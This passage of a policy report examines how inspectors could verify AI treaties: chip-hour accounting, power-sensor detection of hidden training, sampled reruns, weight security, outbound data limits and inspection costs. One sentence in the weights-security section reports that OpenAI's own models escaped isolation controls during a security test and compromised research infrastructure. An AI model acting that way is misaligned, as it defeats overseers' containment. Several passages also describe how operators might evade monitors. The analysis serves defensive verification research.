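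The layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they found, but expect that operators could get around the other three layers until research makes substantial progress. Security features in the chips could give the most precise account because they would record the work directly, but researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of such features in 2024. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that features able to withstand a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. The UK's AI Security Institute has used existing versions to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic, but Anthropic was a willing partner.

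### Counting chip-hours

Cloud companies already keep the records needed for a simple account of each customer's computation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they calculate each customer's total FLOP from the chips' speed, utilisation and active time, and report it to the US Commerce Department or accredited auditors twice a year. The companies would also have to share information, since a customer could split a job between several of them. The utilisation figure would come from the company's own records, so the method is of little use if the company is helping to hide the job.

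Baker and colleagues suggest a version that depends less on the operator's word. Inspectors would use electricity meters to count the hours for which chips were active, then calculate how many hours the declared jobs should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Inspectors would assume a high utilisation, so that an operator could not gain hidden hours by running its jobs more efficiently than inspectors thought possible. But this can make an honest operator look guilty. If inspectors assume 45% and the operator achieves only 40%, 11% of the chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for about 16 runs of 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors could help the operator improve its efficiency, but some variation would remain. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Inspectors could correct for a regular daily cycle,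 but they would have to identify many such effects to bring sigma down to 0.24%.

Repeated work creates another gap. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. The chips perform these operations twice, but a calculation of what the job required includes them only once. If an operator said that repeats added 10% to its work when they added 5%, the difference would hide about six runs of 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues would limit how much repetition an operator may claim. Allowing none would make training considerably less efficient but have little effect on inference, which normally repeats no work.

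### Power sensors as meters

Every operation uses energy, but a power meter alone doesn't solve these problems, because inspectors can't convert energy into operations unless they know a lot about the job. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work such a meter could miss. In their measurements on Nvidia's A100, the energy used per operation varied by a factor of 25, depending mainly on the number format. Within one 16-bit format, it still varied by a factor of two with the data.

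The table shows the most hidden work that the meter could not rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity. The last column applies these shares, measured on single A100s, to the example cluster of 100,000 H100s. The knowledge or assumptions in each row carry over to the rows below it.

| What inspectors know or assume | Hidden work not ruled out | Equivalent runs of 10^25 FLOP a year |
|---|---|---|
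| The number format of the declared work | 116% | 370 |
| The chip's clock speed, and the energy cost of the declared work from a rerun | 34% | 110 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the AI workloads tested | 7.1% | 22 |
| The chip was never in a cold, unused state | 5.9% | 19 |

The first figure exceeds 100% because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. All four are worst cases in which every uncertainty favours the cheat, so they can't be compared with a sigma. But in a trial on one chip, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of its capacity without raising the energy total above what an honest job could have used. Inspectors also can't yet reliably observe the clock speed of a chip they don't control. Without knowing that speed, they can't lower the limit below about 100% by rerunning the declared work.

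Power sensors are much better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used the power draw of one H200 to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were new to the classifier. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) achieved 98% across nine types of chip, using the chips' own readings. Both classifiers did worse when the operator disguised the training. The first detected one disguise only 48 to 88% of the time until the researchers added a further test, which raised this to at least 98%. The second detected a similar disguise only 43% of the time. Inspectors could still notice a long, undisguised run despite errors of 2 or 3%, but such errors are too large for a balance in which the missing run is 0.79%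 of the total.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector only on permitted work, in this case inference and idling, and had it flag everything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference on one H200, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. But the false alarms in the test were brief and took up at most about 0.1% of the time, so about 100 chips or fewer would be in false alarm at any moment. A year-long hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would keep about 800 chips in alarm, or set off short alarms on many more. Inspectors could therefore look for groups of alarms, although nobody has yet tested this on a cluster.

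The detector also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator runs training while inspectors are making the recording, the detector may later miss hidden training without giving any sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording, repeat it on several days and include every type of job the operator is allowed to run. Kimpson's test covered one small model, while a commercial data centre runs many models under changing loads.

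### Rerunning a sample of jobs

Computation is much easier to inspect than plutonium in one respect, because a computing job can leave behind everything needed to repeat it: the code, the data, the starting weights and the settings. Inspectors can rerun part of the job and see whether they get the result the operator recorded. They can therefore divide the operator's log into segments, treat each segment as an item and check a random sample.

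Suppose the log for the 100,000 chips has one entry per chip per day, or 36.5 million entries a year. To disguise a run of 10^25 FLOP as permitted work, the operator would have to falsify about 289,000 of them. An inspector using the IAEA's sampling formula would need to check 291 entries for a 90% chance of selecting at least one false one. Detecting a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 2,900 checks. For a cluster the size of Colossus 2, where a balance would need a sigma of 0.016%, about 4,400 checks would be enough to detect a run of 10^25 FLOP.

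Real training jobs don't divide so neatly. Developers save the weights at intervals, and inspectors would rerun the work between one saved copy and the next. If each segment took 10,000 chips an hour, 291 reruns would take 2.9 million chip-hours, or about 0.3% of the cluster's yearly total. That is still modest, but inspectors would need access to a fairly large cluster of their own.

Reruns test only what is in the log, so inspectors also need evidence that the log is complete. An operator could leave the hidden job out and record the chips as idle, or claim that a permitted job took longer than it did. The log would have to assign every hour of every chip either to a job or to idle time. Power sensors could check the idle hours, since showing whether a chip was working is much easier than counting its operations. A rerun would show roughly how long a permitted job should take. Hidden work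 could still use the spare capacity of chips that are running a permitted job, and a detector like Kimpson's could look for it there. Inspectors would still use a balance, but they would no longer rely on it alone to detect the hidden job.

The operator must also be unable to rewrite the log after learning which entries inspectors want to see. To prevent rewriting, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a network tap on each connection between the cluster and the outside world. Each tap would calculate a hash of the passing data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors would later choose hashes at random, and for each one the operator would have to produce the matching data and show that a declared job had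 generated it. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The taps would make it hard to get a hidden job's results out of the building, but would not stop the job from running. Taps between the chips would reveal more about the work, but would have to handle far more data. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap on one server's connections could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, and a tap on a single chip's fastest connections could fill it in less than a second. Such taps would have to save random samples or analyse the data as it passed.

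### When a rerun proves something

An honest rerun may not match the original exactly, because computers round their results. If a machine rounds every sum to a whole number, then 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when it adds from left to right, but 101 when it adds the two small numbers first. AI chips add up long lists of numbers, often in an order that varies from run to run, so small differences are normal.

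Baker and colleagues think inference can be rerun exactly if the operator records the program's random choices, inspectors rerun whole batches of requests, and the model uses whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition doesn't matter. Training is harder to repeat exactly on ordinary graphics chips, though Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully repeatable hardware. Where exact repetition isn't possible, inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept. Any tolerance leaves some room for cheating, though in some training experiments the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

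A matching result also doesn't prove that the operator did all the work it logged. An operator could run a job once and list it five times, and all five entries would pass a rerun. Inspectors could search the log for near-duplicates and insist that they be rare. An operator could also pad its code with useless operations and then skip them, which is harder to detect. Inspectors would have to examine the code, perhaps with an AI model's help.

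Researchers have proposed choosing a training run's starting weights and data order at random, in a way that inspectors can verify, so that nobody can construct a false training history in advance. Such defences have had only limited testing. The data order also cannot be fixed in advance in reinforcement learning when the model generates its own data during training, and this kind of training has become important for building developers' best models.

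The reruns need hardware that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe a separate cluster whose chips the inspectorate would supply and guard, while the operator controlled what information left the building. This arrangement would protect the operator's code and weights from theft, but it would add some expense and inconvenience. Storing the data would cost less, and for inference they estimate that it would add around 0.01% to the cost of running the model.

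### Does a closed balance show that the work was allowed?

Even if the account balances perfectly, critics of compute accounting can object that a total in FLOP is little evidence of whether the work was permitted. A year of answering customers' questions and a year of forbidden training can use the same number of FLOP. Power readings may not be enough to tell them apart either. Ansari notes that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. In nuclear safeguards, by contrast, missing plutonium is a problem regardless of its intended use.

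This objection would be decisive if inspectors had only the total. In the system that Baker and colleagues propose, inspectors would use the balance only to check that the log leaves out no large job. They would then judge each job in the log by testing its model, data and code. Similarly, under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the state would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing before it began. A run missing from the log would therefore be a violation regardless of its purpose.

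That reply works well for limits on training but less well for limits on how people use a finished model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research. Inspectors might have to read a sample of the requests and answers, and nobody knows how reliably they could recognise a forbidden use. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from use, because a model can spend much of a training run generating answers, as it would for customers.

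### Article VII and switching chips off

Article VII of the draft treaty would require continuous on-site verification of chip use at every declared site with more than 16 H100-equivalents. The treaty's technical body would choose the methods, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, features in the chips, declarations of each workload, and reruns of declared workloads. It could also restrict the hardware. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could let a site run existing models but not train large new ones. Training methods that work across scattered sites could weaken this safeguard, and the treaty would restrict research into them.

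If the technical body decides that the available methods can't provide enough assurance, paragraph 3 requires the operator to switch the chips off, with inspectors or other approved methods continually confirming that they stay off. A chip without power does no computation, so the expected reading is zero and inspectors can return to counts, seals and cameras instead of calculating a balance. They no longer need to know how many operations a watt represents or whether a job was training.

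Scher and colleagues expect that current chips would need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown until the technology matures. The tests from 2026 support that view. Power sensors have detected hidden training on single chips, but no published test has balanced the computation of a whole cluster, and reruns depend on logs and trusted hardware that operators don't yet have. A strict technical body might therefore have to order many shutdowns in the treaty's first years. Governments would lose the use of very expensive equipment but would keep the chips. A state that expelled the inspectors and switched 100,000 H100s back on could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in three days.

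## Can model weights be counted at all?

Switching off a cluster stops its computation but doesn't erase the models it has already trained. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

Item accountancy and bulk accountancy both rely on conservation: if a chip or a kilogram of plutonium turns up in one place, it must be missing from another. This is not true of files. Suppose a site declares three copies of a model, and somebody makes a fourth and takes it away. Inspectors count three copies at the start of the year and three at the end, so the material unaccounted for is

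MUF = (3 + 0 − 0) − 3 = 0

Measuring the stock in terabytes instead of copies also gives zero. Sampling fails too, because the IAEA's formula depends on d, the number of items the diverter has to empty. Copying empties none, so d is zero and the chance of missing the diversion is 100%, even if inspectors check every file.

The significant quantity is one copy, because whoever has one can make more. A competitor could run a stolen model at "negligible marginal cost", according to *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to protect weights in a chip's memory. The conversion time is only the time it takes to load the weights. For one terabyte, that is 100 seconds on a server that reads 10 gigabytes a second, which is too short for any schedule of inspection visits.

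Inspectors can still verify that a file is the declared one, that a declared copy is in a sealed place, and that little data has left a site.

### Fingerprints

A hash, the short code that network taps would record, can also identify a file, because nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If states registered the hash of every approved model, inspectors could recalculate it on site to confirm that the operator was running the model regulators had tested. They would have to trust the computer that did the calculation, but they wouldn't need to remove the weights. They would need the same check when rerunning a sample of jobs, to make sure they started from the right weights.

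Fingerprints are of little use for finding hidden copies, because changing one weight by a trivial amount leaves the model working as before but means its hash no longer matches the register. Inspectors would have to find the altered file first, and could then recognise it by comparing its weights with the original's. Nearly all of them would match, which would not happen with two separately trained models.

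### Sealed copies

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for guarding weights. Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from the RAND Corporation, means protection that could plausibly stop the world's most capable states. The draft standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building and cut off from outside networks. The computers there would run only software that the developer had tested and signed, and two people would have to approve critical operations.

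Inspectors could add their own seals and cameras to such an enclave, as they do at a plutonium store. This would preserve continuity of knowledge about the copy inside, but it would not rule out other copies. A copy made before the enclave was sealed would go uncounted, like a chip left out of the opening inventory. Developers also save many versions of a model during training, so the enclave would have to be in place before training began.

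Encryption could let inspectors count chips instead of copies of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to decrypt the weights only inside the chip. If no unencrypted copy existed anywhere, a copied file would be useless without a chip that held the key. But the operator would have to show that it had kept no spare key, which is as hard to prove as the absence of a spare file. The hardware isn't ready either. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host server's processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs don't protect against physical attacks.

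### How much data has left

Large models are big files, and Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte" in its risk report of February 2026. Inspectors can take advantage of this by limiting how fast data can leave a site:

transfer time = file size ÷ outbound rate

One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so at 1 gigabit (10^9 bits) per second it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

| Outbound limit | 1-terabyte model | 3-terabyte model |
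|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.8 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 28 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 278 days |

A limit on how much data can leave a data centre applies whatever method a thief uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the limit in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices an attempted theft.

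However, this only sets an upper bound. At 1 megabit per second, up to 10.8 gigabytes can leave each day, and a meter doesn't distinguish answers to customers from 1% of a model. After 37 days, inspectors could say that no more than 40% of a one-terabyte file had left through the metered connection, but not that none had. After 93 days, they could no longer rule out a complete copy. The meter also doesn't measure data that left before it was installed or by another route.

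A tight limit on outgoing data suits a research site better than a public service. At about four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), 1 megabit per second carries some 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 people who each receive 50. A service answering a million people at once would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in 83 minutes. The defender can lower the limit by compressing the answers, because text compresses much better than weights do. If compression made the answers ten times smaller, the service would need only 160 megabits per second, and a terabyte would take 14 hours to leave. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, so other sites need different controls.

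### The security of weights today

States are responsible for protecting their nuclear material against theft, while safeguards check the states themselves. Published work on securing model weights mostly addresses theft. A developer's security controls would be weak evidence of compliance with a treaty, because the developer could switch them off or its government could order it to.

Developers don't claim they can protect model weights from the strongest thieves. Anthropic's February report says its security protects the weights of its more capable models against most attackers outside governments, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's August report added that no frontier developer currently meets the standard for protecting against such attackers. It also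 warned that the incentive to steal weights grows as developers close off other ways to extract a model's abilities.

Controls have become stricter. In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on outbound data. By the end of August 2026, its computing clusters blocked all outbound traffic by default and fewer accounts had standing access to systems containing weights, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by several people. None of these descriptions includes a number an inspector could check, such as the maximum rate at which data can leave. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for quantitative containment thresholds because it had stated none.

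Independent assessments are no more reassuring. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks securing weights against the most capable adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that some developers have made no public security commitments. Thiergart and colleagues are working to make security that can withstand state attackers possible by 2028 or 2029.

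The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weaker evidence that no theft has occurred than it would be for plutonium or chips, because nothing goes missing from the owner's stock when weights are copied.

Incidents in 2026 show that access controls and isolation can fail. In April, Anthropic learned that contractors at its data-labelling vendors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. They did not take its weights. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company's own models got past the controls meant to isolate them during a security test and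 compromised parts of its research infrastructure.

### Released weights

Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download. People can then copy, modify and pass on the model without the developer's knowledge, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models "cannot be recalled or contained". A register could record a released model's fingerprint but not who has copies of the model.

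Open models are not far behind closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites an estimate of six months to a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several months. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model in August 2025. A treaty could not take such abilities back, but it could ban further releases, and inspectors could check that ban fairly easily because a public release is visible to everyone.

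The lag also suggests how strict a limit on outbound data needs to be. At about 250 kilobits per second, a thief would need a year to copy out a one-terabyte model, and by then an open model might be just as good. But if a treaty stopped new releases, a stolen model would keep its value for longer and the limit would have to be lower.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, which gives the new model some of the original's abilities without anyone copying the original's file. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement on tests of high-risk abilities. If each transcript had 20,000 tokens, 10,000 transcripts would total about 800 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of a one-terabyte model. A connection of 1 megabit per second could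 transmit them in under two hours.

Anthropic now has its newest public model hide or paraphrase much of its intermediate reasoning. In the company's tests, this clearly reduced how much another model learned about coding and hacking when trained to copy it, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls these defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them. OpenAI's *Security* page also lists a coordinated distillation campaign that the company disrupted, dated 30 September 2026.

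Fingerprints can't identify a distilled model because its weights are new. But training one takes chips and computing time that inspectors might detect.

### How nuclear practice treats weapon designs

Weapon designs are the closest nuclear counterpart to model weights, and nobody tries to count them. Governments classify the designs and control exports of related technology, while inspectors account for the nuclear material. OpenAI's framework also separates knowledge from material in explaining why nuclear risks differ from biological ones: a working nuclear weapon requires classified expertise as well as fissile material and specialised equipment.

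Secrecy alone has a poor record. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and one of the studies that Hatz reviews concludes that key ideas about powerful AI would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos. Libya gave up weapon drawings it had obtained from the A. Q. Khan smuggling network, and the IAEA placed them under seal. In 2008 the agency reported that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, existed in electronic form. The seals protected one set of papers, but inspectors couldn't tell from them how many other copies existed.

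Nuclear safeguards can tolerate leaked weapon designs because a state that obtains one still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can look for. Model weights are closer to a finished product than a design is, since their holder needs only computers to use them.

### Chips as the limit on running a model

Some researchers conclude that inspectors should treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material, because running a large model takes a lot of hardware. This is a good argument for large-scale use. Suppose a model has 10^12 weights of one byte each and uses all of them for every token. Each token then takes about 2 × 10^12 operations. At 40% utilisation, which is generous for this work, an H100 produces about 200 tokens a second, enough for four copies running in parallel at 50 tokens a second each. Running 100,000 copies would take 25,000 H100s, or 2.5 times the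 10,000 chips used here as a significant quantity.

The argument is much weaker for a few copies. The model's one terabyte fits in the combined memory of 16 H100s, which the MIRI draft treaty would allow at an unmonitored site. Those chips could run 64 copies in parallel, and inspectors would have no reason to visit.

It weakens further as models need less hardware. If the computation and memory needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the pace assumed earlier for training, then after two years 100,000 copies of an equally capable model would need about 2,800 H100s instead of 25,000, and the smallest useful installation would shrink from 16 chips to two. Horowitz and Kahn write in AI Frontiers that states will have far less reason to stockpile advanced chips if open models are good enough for most military and commercial work.

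Chips are still the better thing to count, because an inventory can show that a chip is missing but not that a file has been copied. Counting chips protects against some dangers more than others. For at least the next few years, a state that wanted to run 100,000 AI researchers around the clock would need thousands of chips, and inspectors would have a chance of noticing. A group that wanted one model's help with a biological weapon might need only a single server, which neither a chip count nor a register of weights would reveal.

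## What would inspection cost, and what would it give away?

An inspectorate that counted the world's AI chips would need staff, money and permission to enter data centres, whose owners would worry about what inspectors learned inside. The IAEA has dealt with both problems for decades, so its figures are a good starting point for an estimate.

### The IAEA's workload

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The IAEA reported work at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024, so an average site gets two or three visits a year. Some get many more; inspectors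 made 31 visits to four British facilities in 2025, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*.

The amount of nuclear material under safeguards passed 200,000 significant quantities by the end of the 2010s and has grown since. Most of it is plutonium in spent fuel, which inspectors can count as items.

The IAEA has €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, or 39% of its operating budget, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Member states refused a proposed 3.8% adjustment for higher prices, so the total budget stayed at its 2025 level while the workload grew. This budget pays for inspections, but the agency increasingly depends on voluntary contributions to develop new instruments and methods, according to *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). Some members also pay late, and the European Union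 complains in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* that €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025, was still outstanding.

The IAEA Bulletin (2022) put the safeguards staff at about 870, including a core group of about 275 inspectors. In 2023, the IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications, or about 4.6 days on each. Dividing the 2026 verification budget by those 14,302 days gives about €12,000 per day in the field, including the cost of laboratories, cameras and the analysts in Vienna.

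### An estimate for AI chips

Suppose inspectors had to cover the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, all of them in data centres above 10 megawatts. Published estimates of the number of data centres that large range from 335 to 1,325. Many of these hold no AI chips, and Epoch AI's 99 listed sites have almost half of the world's AI computing capacity, so the number of sites inspectors would have to visit is probably closer to the lower figure.

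The table applies the IAEA's sampling formula to this stock, for a 90% chance of detection. It assumes that inspectors check the same share of chips at every site, spend ten minutes per chip, work eight hours a day and recognise every dummy they select.

| Missing chips to detect | Inventories per year | Share of chips checked each time | Inspector-days of checking per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 | 0.023% | 1,200 |
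| 1,000 | 12 | 0.23% | 11,600 |
| 16 | 1 | 13.4% | 56,400 |

The number of inventories per year follows from the training times worked out earlier, which were about a month for the first two goals and two years for 16 chips.

For the two larger goals, most of the cost would come from visiting the sites rather than checking the chips. At each site, the goal of 1,000 would require about 139 checks, which one inspector could finish in three days. Monthly visits to 335 sites would total 4,020 a year. At the IAEA's average of 4.6 days per visit, they would take about 18,300 days in the field and cost €220 million. The inspectorate would need about 350 inspectors if each spent as many days in the field as the IAEA's do. With 1,325 sites, the cost would rise to about €870 million and the number of inspectors to 1,400.

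These sums are small compared with the price of the hardware. Even €870 million a year comes to €43 per chip, and an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. A small fee on each chip sold could cover the inspections, and the inspectorate would avoid the trouble the IAEA has with unpaid contributions.

An inspectorate could also save money by concentrating its visits, as the IAEA does. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how analysts list the routes each state could take to acquire material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. Routes that are quick or involve sensitive material, such as separated plutonium, receive the most inspection. An AI inspectorate would likewise spend most of its effort on the few states that already have large clusters and could divert chips within days.

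Random selection would reduce the cost further but give less assurance. If inspectors visited a random fifth of the 335 sites each month, the cost would fall to about €44 million. But if all 10,000 missing chips came from one site, inspectors would have only a 20% chance, the IAEA's low verification level, of going there before the chips completed a run of 10^25 FLOP.

The estimate covers only the chip count. Verifying what the chips compute could require many more people. Resident inspectors are one option under the draft treaty, and keeping one person at a post around the clock takes about five staff. If an American and a Chinese inspector had to be present at each of 335 sites at all times, the inspectorate would need about 3,350 people, almost four times the IAEA's safeguards staff. Technical meters could replace many of these inspectors, but nobody has shown that they work on a whole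 cluster.

### What could start first

Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's verification tools with possible counterparts for AI. The ratings take account of technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, who would be willing to use each tool, and how soon it could be ready. Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail:

- **Open-source monitoring: high feasibility.** The IAEA has a database that automatically collects news reports, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts about nuclear activities. It updates twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each entry. A research group could build one for AI without permission from any government or company.
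- **Voluntary reporting: medium feasibility.** States can give the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as data on shipping routes. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, and could add summaries of the computing power they use. This depends on the developers' willingness.
- **Itemised hardware inventories: low feasibility for now.** No international body exists that could demand them.

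These ratings measure how easy it would be to start using each tool, and the easiest tools would mostly help least in detecting a diversion. A news database would not reveal that 1,000 chips had left a declared data centre, and a developer hiding a training run would be unlikely to disclose it in a voluntary report. Krawec proposes combining sources, as the IAEA does when it compares states' declarations with inspection results and public information. Public information could then expose a false declaration, for example if a newspaper reported on a data centre that the state had not declared.

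Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) sounds more optimistic. It concludes that, with two preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. The first is developing secure, affordable ways for inspectors to check hardware without exposing private information. The second is building the incomplete first system mentioned earlier, with enough authority to close its gaps quickly.

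Krawec's and Baker's views are compatible. Baker's first system would provide the authority that Krawec says is missing, but governments have not created it. As a first step, Krawec suggests a research initiative within an existing organisation, such as the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, instead of a new treaty body.

### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some suspicious sites. Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that neither number came from a technical calculation. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and the Soviet side also had to consider the opportunities for spying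 that inspections would create. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

Daley draws on *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They argue that the access a state needs to check its rival's compliance can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a crisis or war. An agreement is therefore possible only if

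access needed to detect cheating ≤ access the inspected state can safely allow

Two governments may both want a limit and still fail to agree on one because any access that lets inspectors detect cheating would also reveal too much military information. For example, inspectors who count the chips in a military data centre also learn where it is and how much computing power an attack would destroy.

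Daley argues that AI makes this problem worse because its parts reinforce each other. More monitoring exposes more valuable information. If governments restrict monitoring to protect that information, they are less certain the other side is complying. Better AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but it also lets them infer more about everything else in the data. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite any remaining doubt to demand more access.

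Power readings can help distinguish training from inference. A government that received them from a rival's clusters could check for forbidden training, but it would also learn when the rival's developers were training a new model. If it kept the readings, it could analyse them again years later with better tools.

The trade-off also depends on what the agreement is for. Daley considers a US-Chinese deal in which each side would declare any training run above a certain size and allow it to be monitored. The deal would give each country warning of the other's progress without capping it. That appeals to a country that fears falling behind, but a country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to give its rival any warning, even if inspection methods improve.

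### What each layer reveals

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods into three groups: those that need little or no access to the suspected state, those that need its permission, and those that depend on rules for the hardware. Satellite imaging is in the first group, so a state cannot avoid it by refusing to sign a treaty. The table below ranks the other checks from least to most revealing. The order is a judgement, and a government with secret military clusters might rank the chip count as more revealing.

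| What inspectors check | What they would learn | What the owner would most want to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Number, model and location | Very little, since ASML already knows most of it |
| Chips | Number and model at each site | Military sites, total computing power, secret suppliers |
| Wafers and dies | Output and yield of each product | Yields, test programs and customers' designs |
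| Power and network readings | When chips are busy, and with what kind of work | The timing and size of important training runs |
| Workload records | Code, data, settings and perhaps customers' requests | Most of what a developer knows about building models |

Counting objects generally reveals less than closing a balance. An inspector can identify a lithography machine or a chip without knowing what its owner does with it. To balance dies or computation, inspectors need to know how well the process works, which companies often keep secret.

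Model weights are hard to place in this order because what inspectors learn depends on the method. Inspectors learn almost nothing about a model from a hash of its weights, but a copy of the file gives them the whole model.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification and mentions two approaches, controlling the movement of AI hardware and modifying its design. Controlling movement exposes less, since a register needs to record only where each chip is. A chip modified to report on its own work could reveal much more, depending on what its designers allow it to send.

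### Managed access

Nuclear inspectors also work at plants with secrets to protect. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for managed access, which lets it limit what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others make weapons. The operator might cover equipment, switch off screens or keep inspectors to an agreed route. These restrictions must still let inspectors do their job. At enrichment plants, for example, they can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice and look for changes to the pipework without studying the centrifuges' design.

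The standard safeguards agreement also lets a state request a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors measure everything that enters and leaves the area but do not need to watch what happens inside. They therefore know less about material held up in the equipment.

A chip factory could ask to keep inspectors out of the area around its test machines, so that they would not see the test programs. Inspectors could still calculate the yield by counting the wafers going in and the good dies coming out. The inspectorate would have to promise to keep that figure confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations.

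Managed access would work better for a chip count. An operator could cover the labels on cables and networking equipment, let inspectors choose racks at random, and have its own staff remove chips from those racks for testing. The inspectors would still learn how many chips the site had, but little about how the operator had connected them.

Workload records need stronger protection. In the 1990s, American and Russian scientists began developing "information barriers" for nuclear warheads. A detector inside a sealed box would measure a warhead's radiation, compare it with secret reference values and show only a green or red light. The host had to be sure the box did not leak secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure the host had not rigged it to show green.

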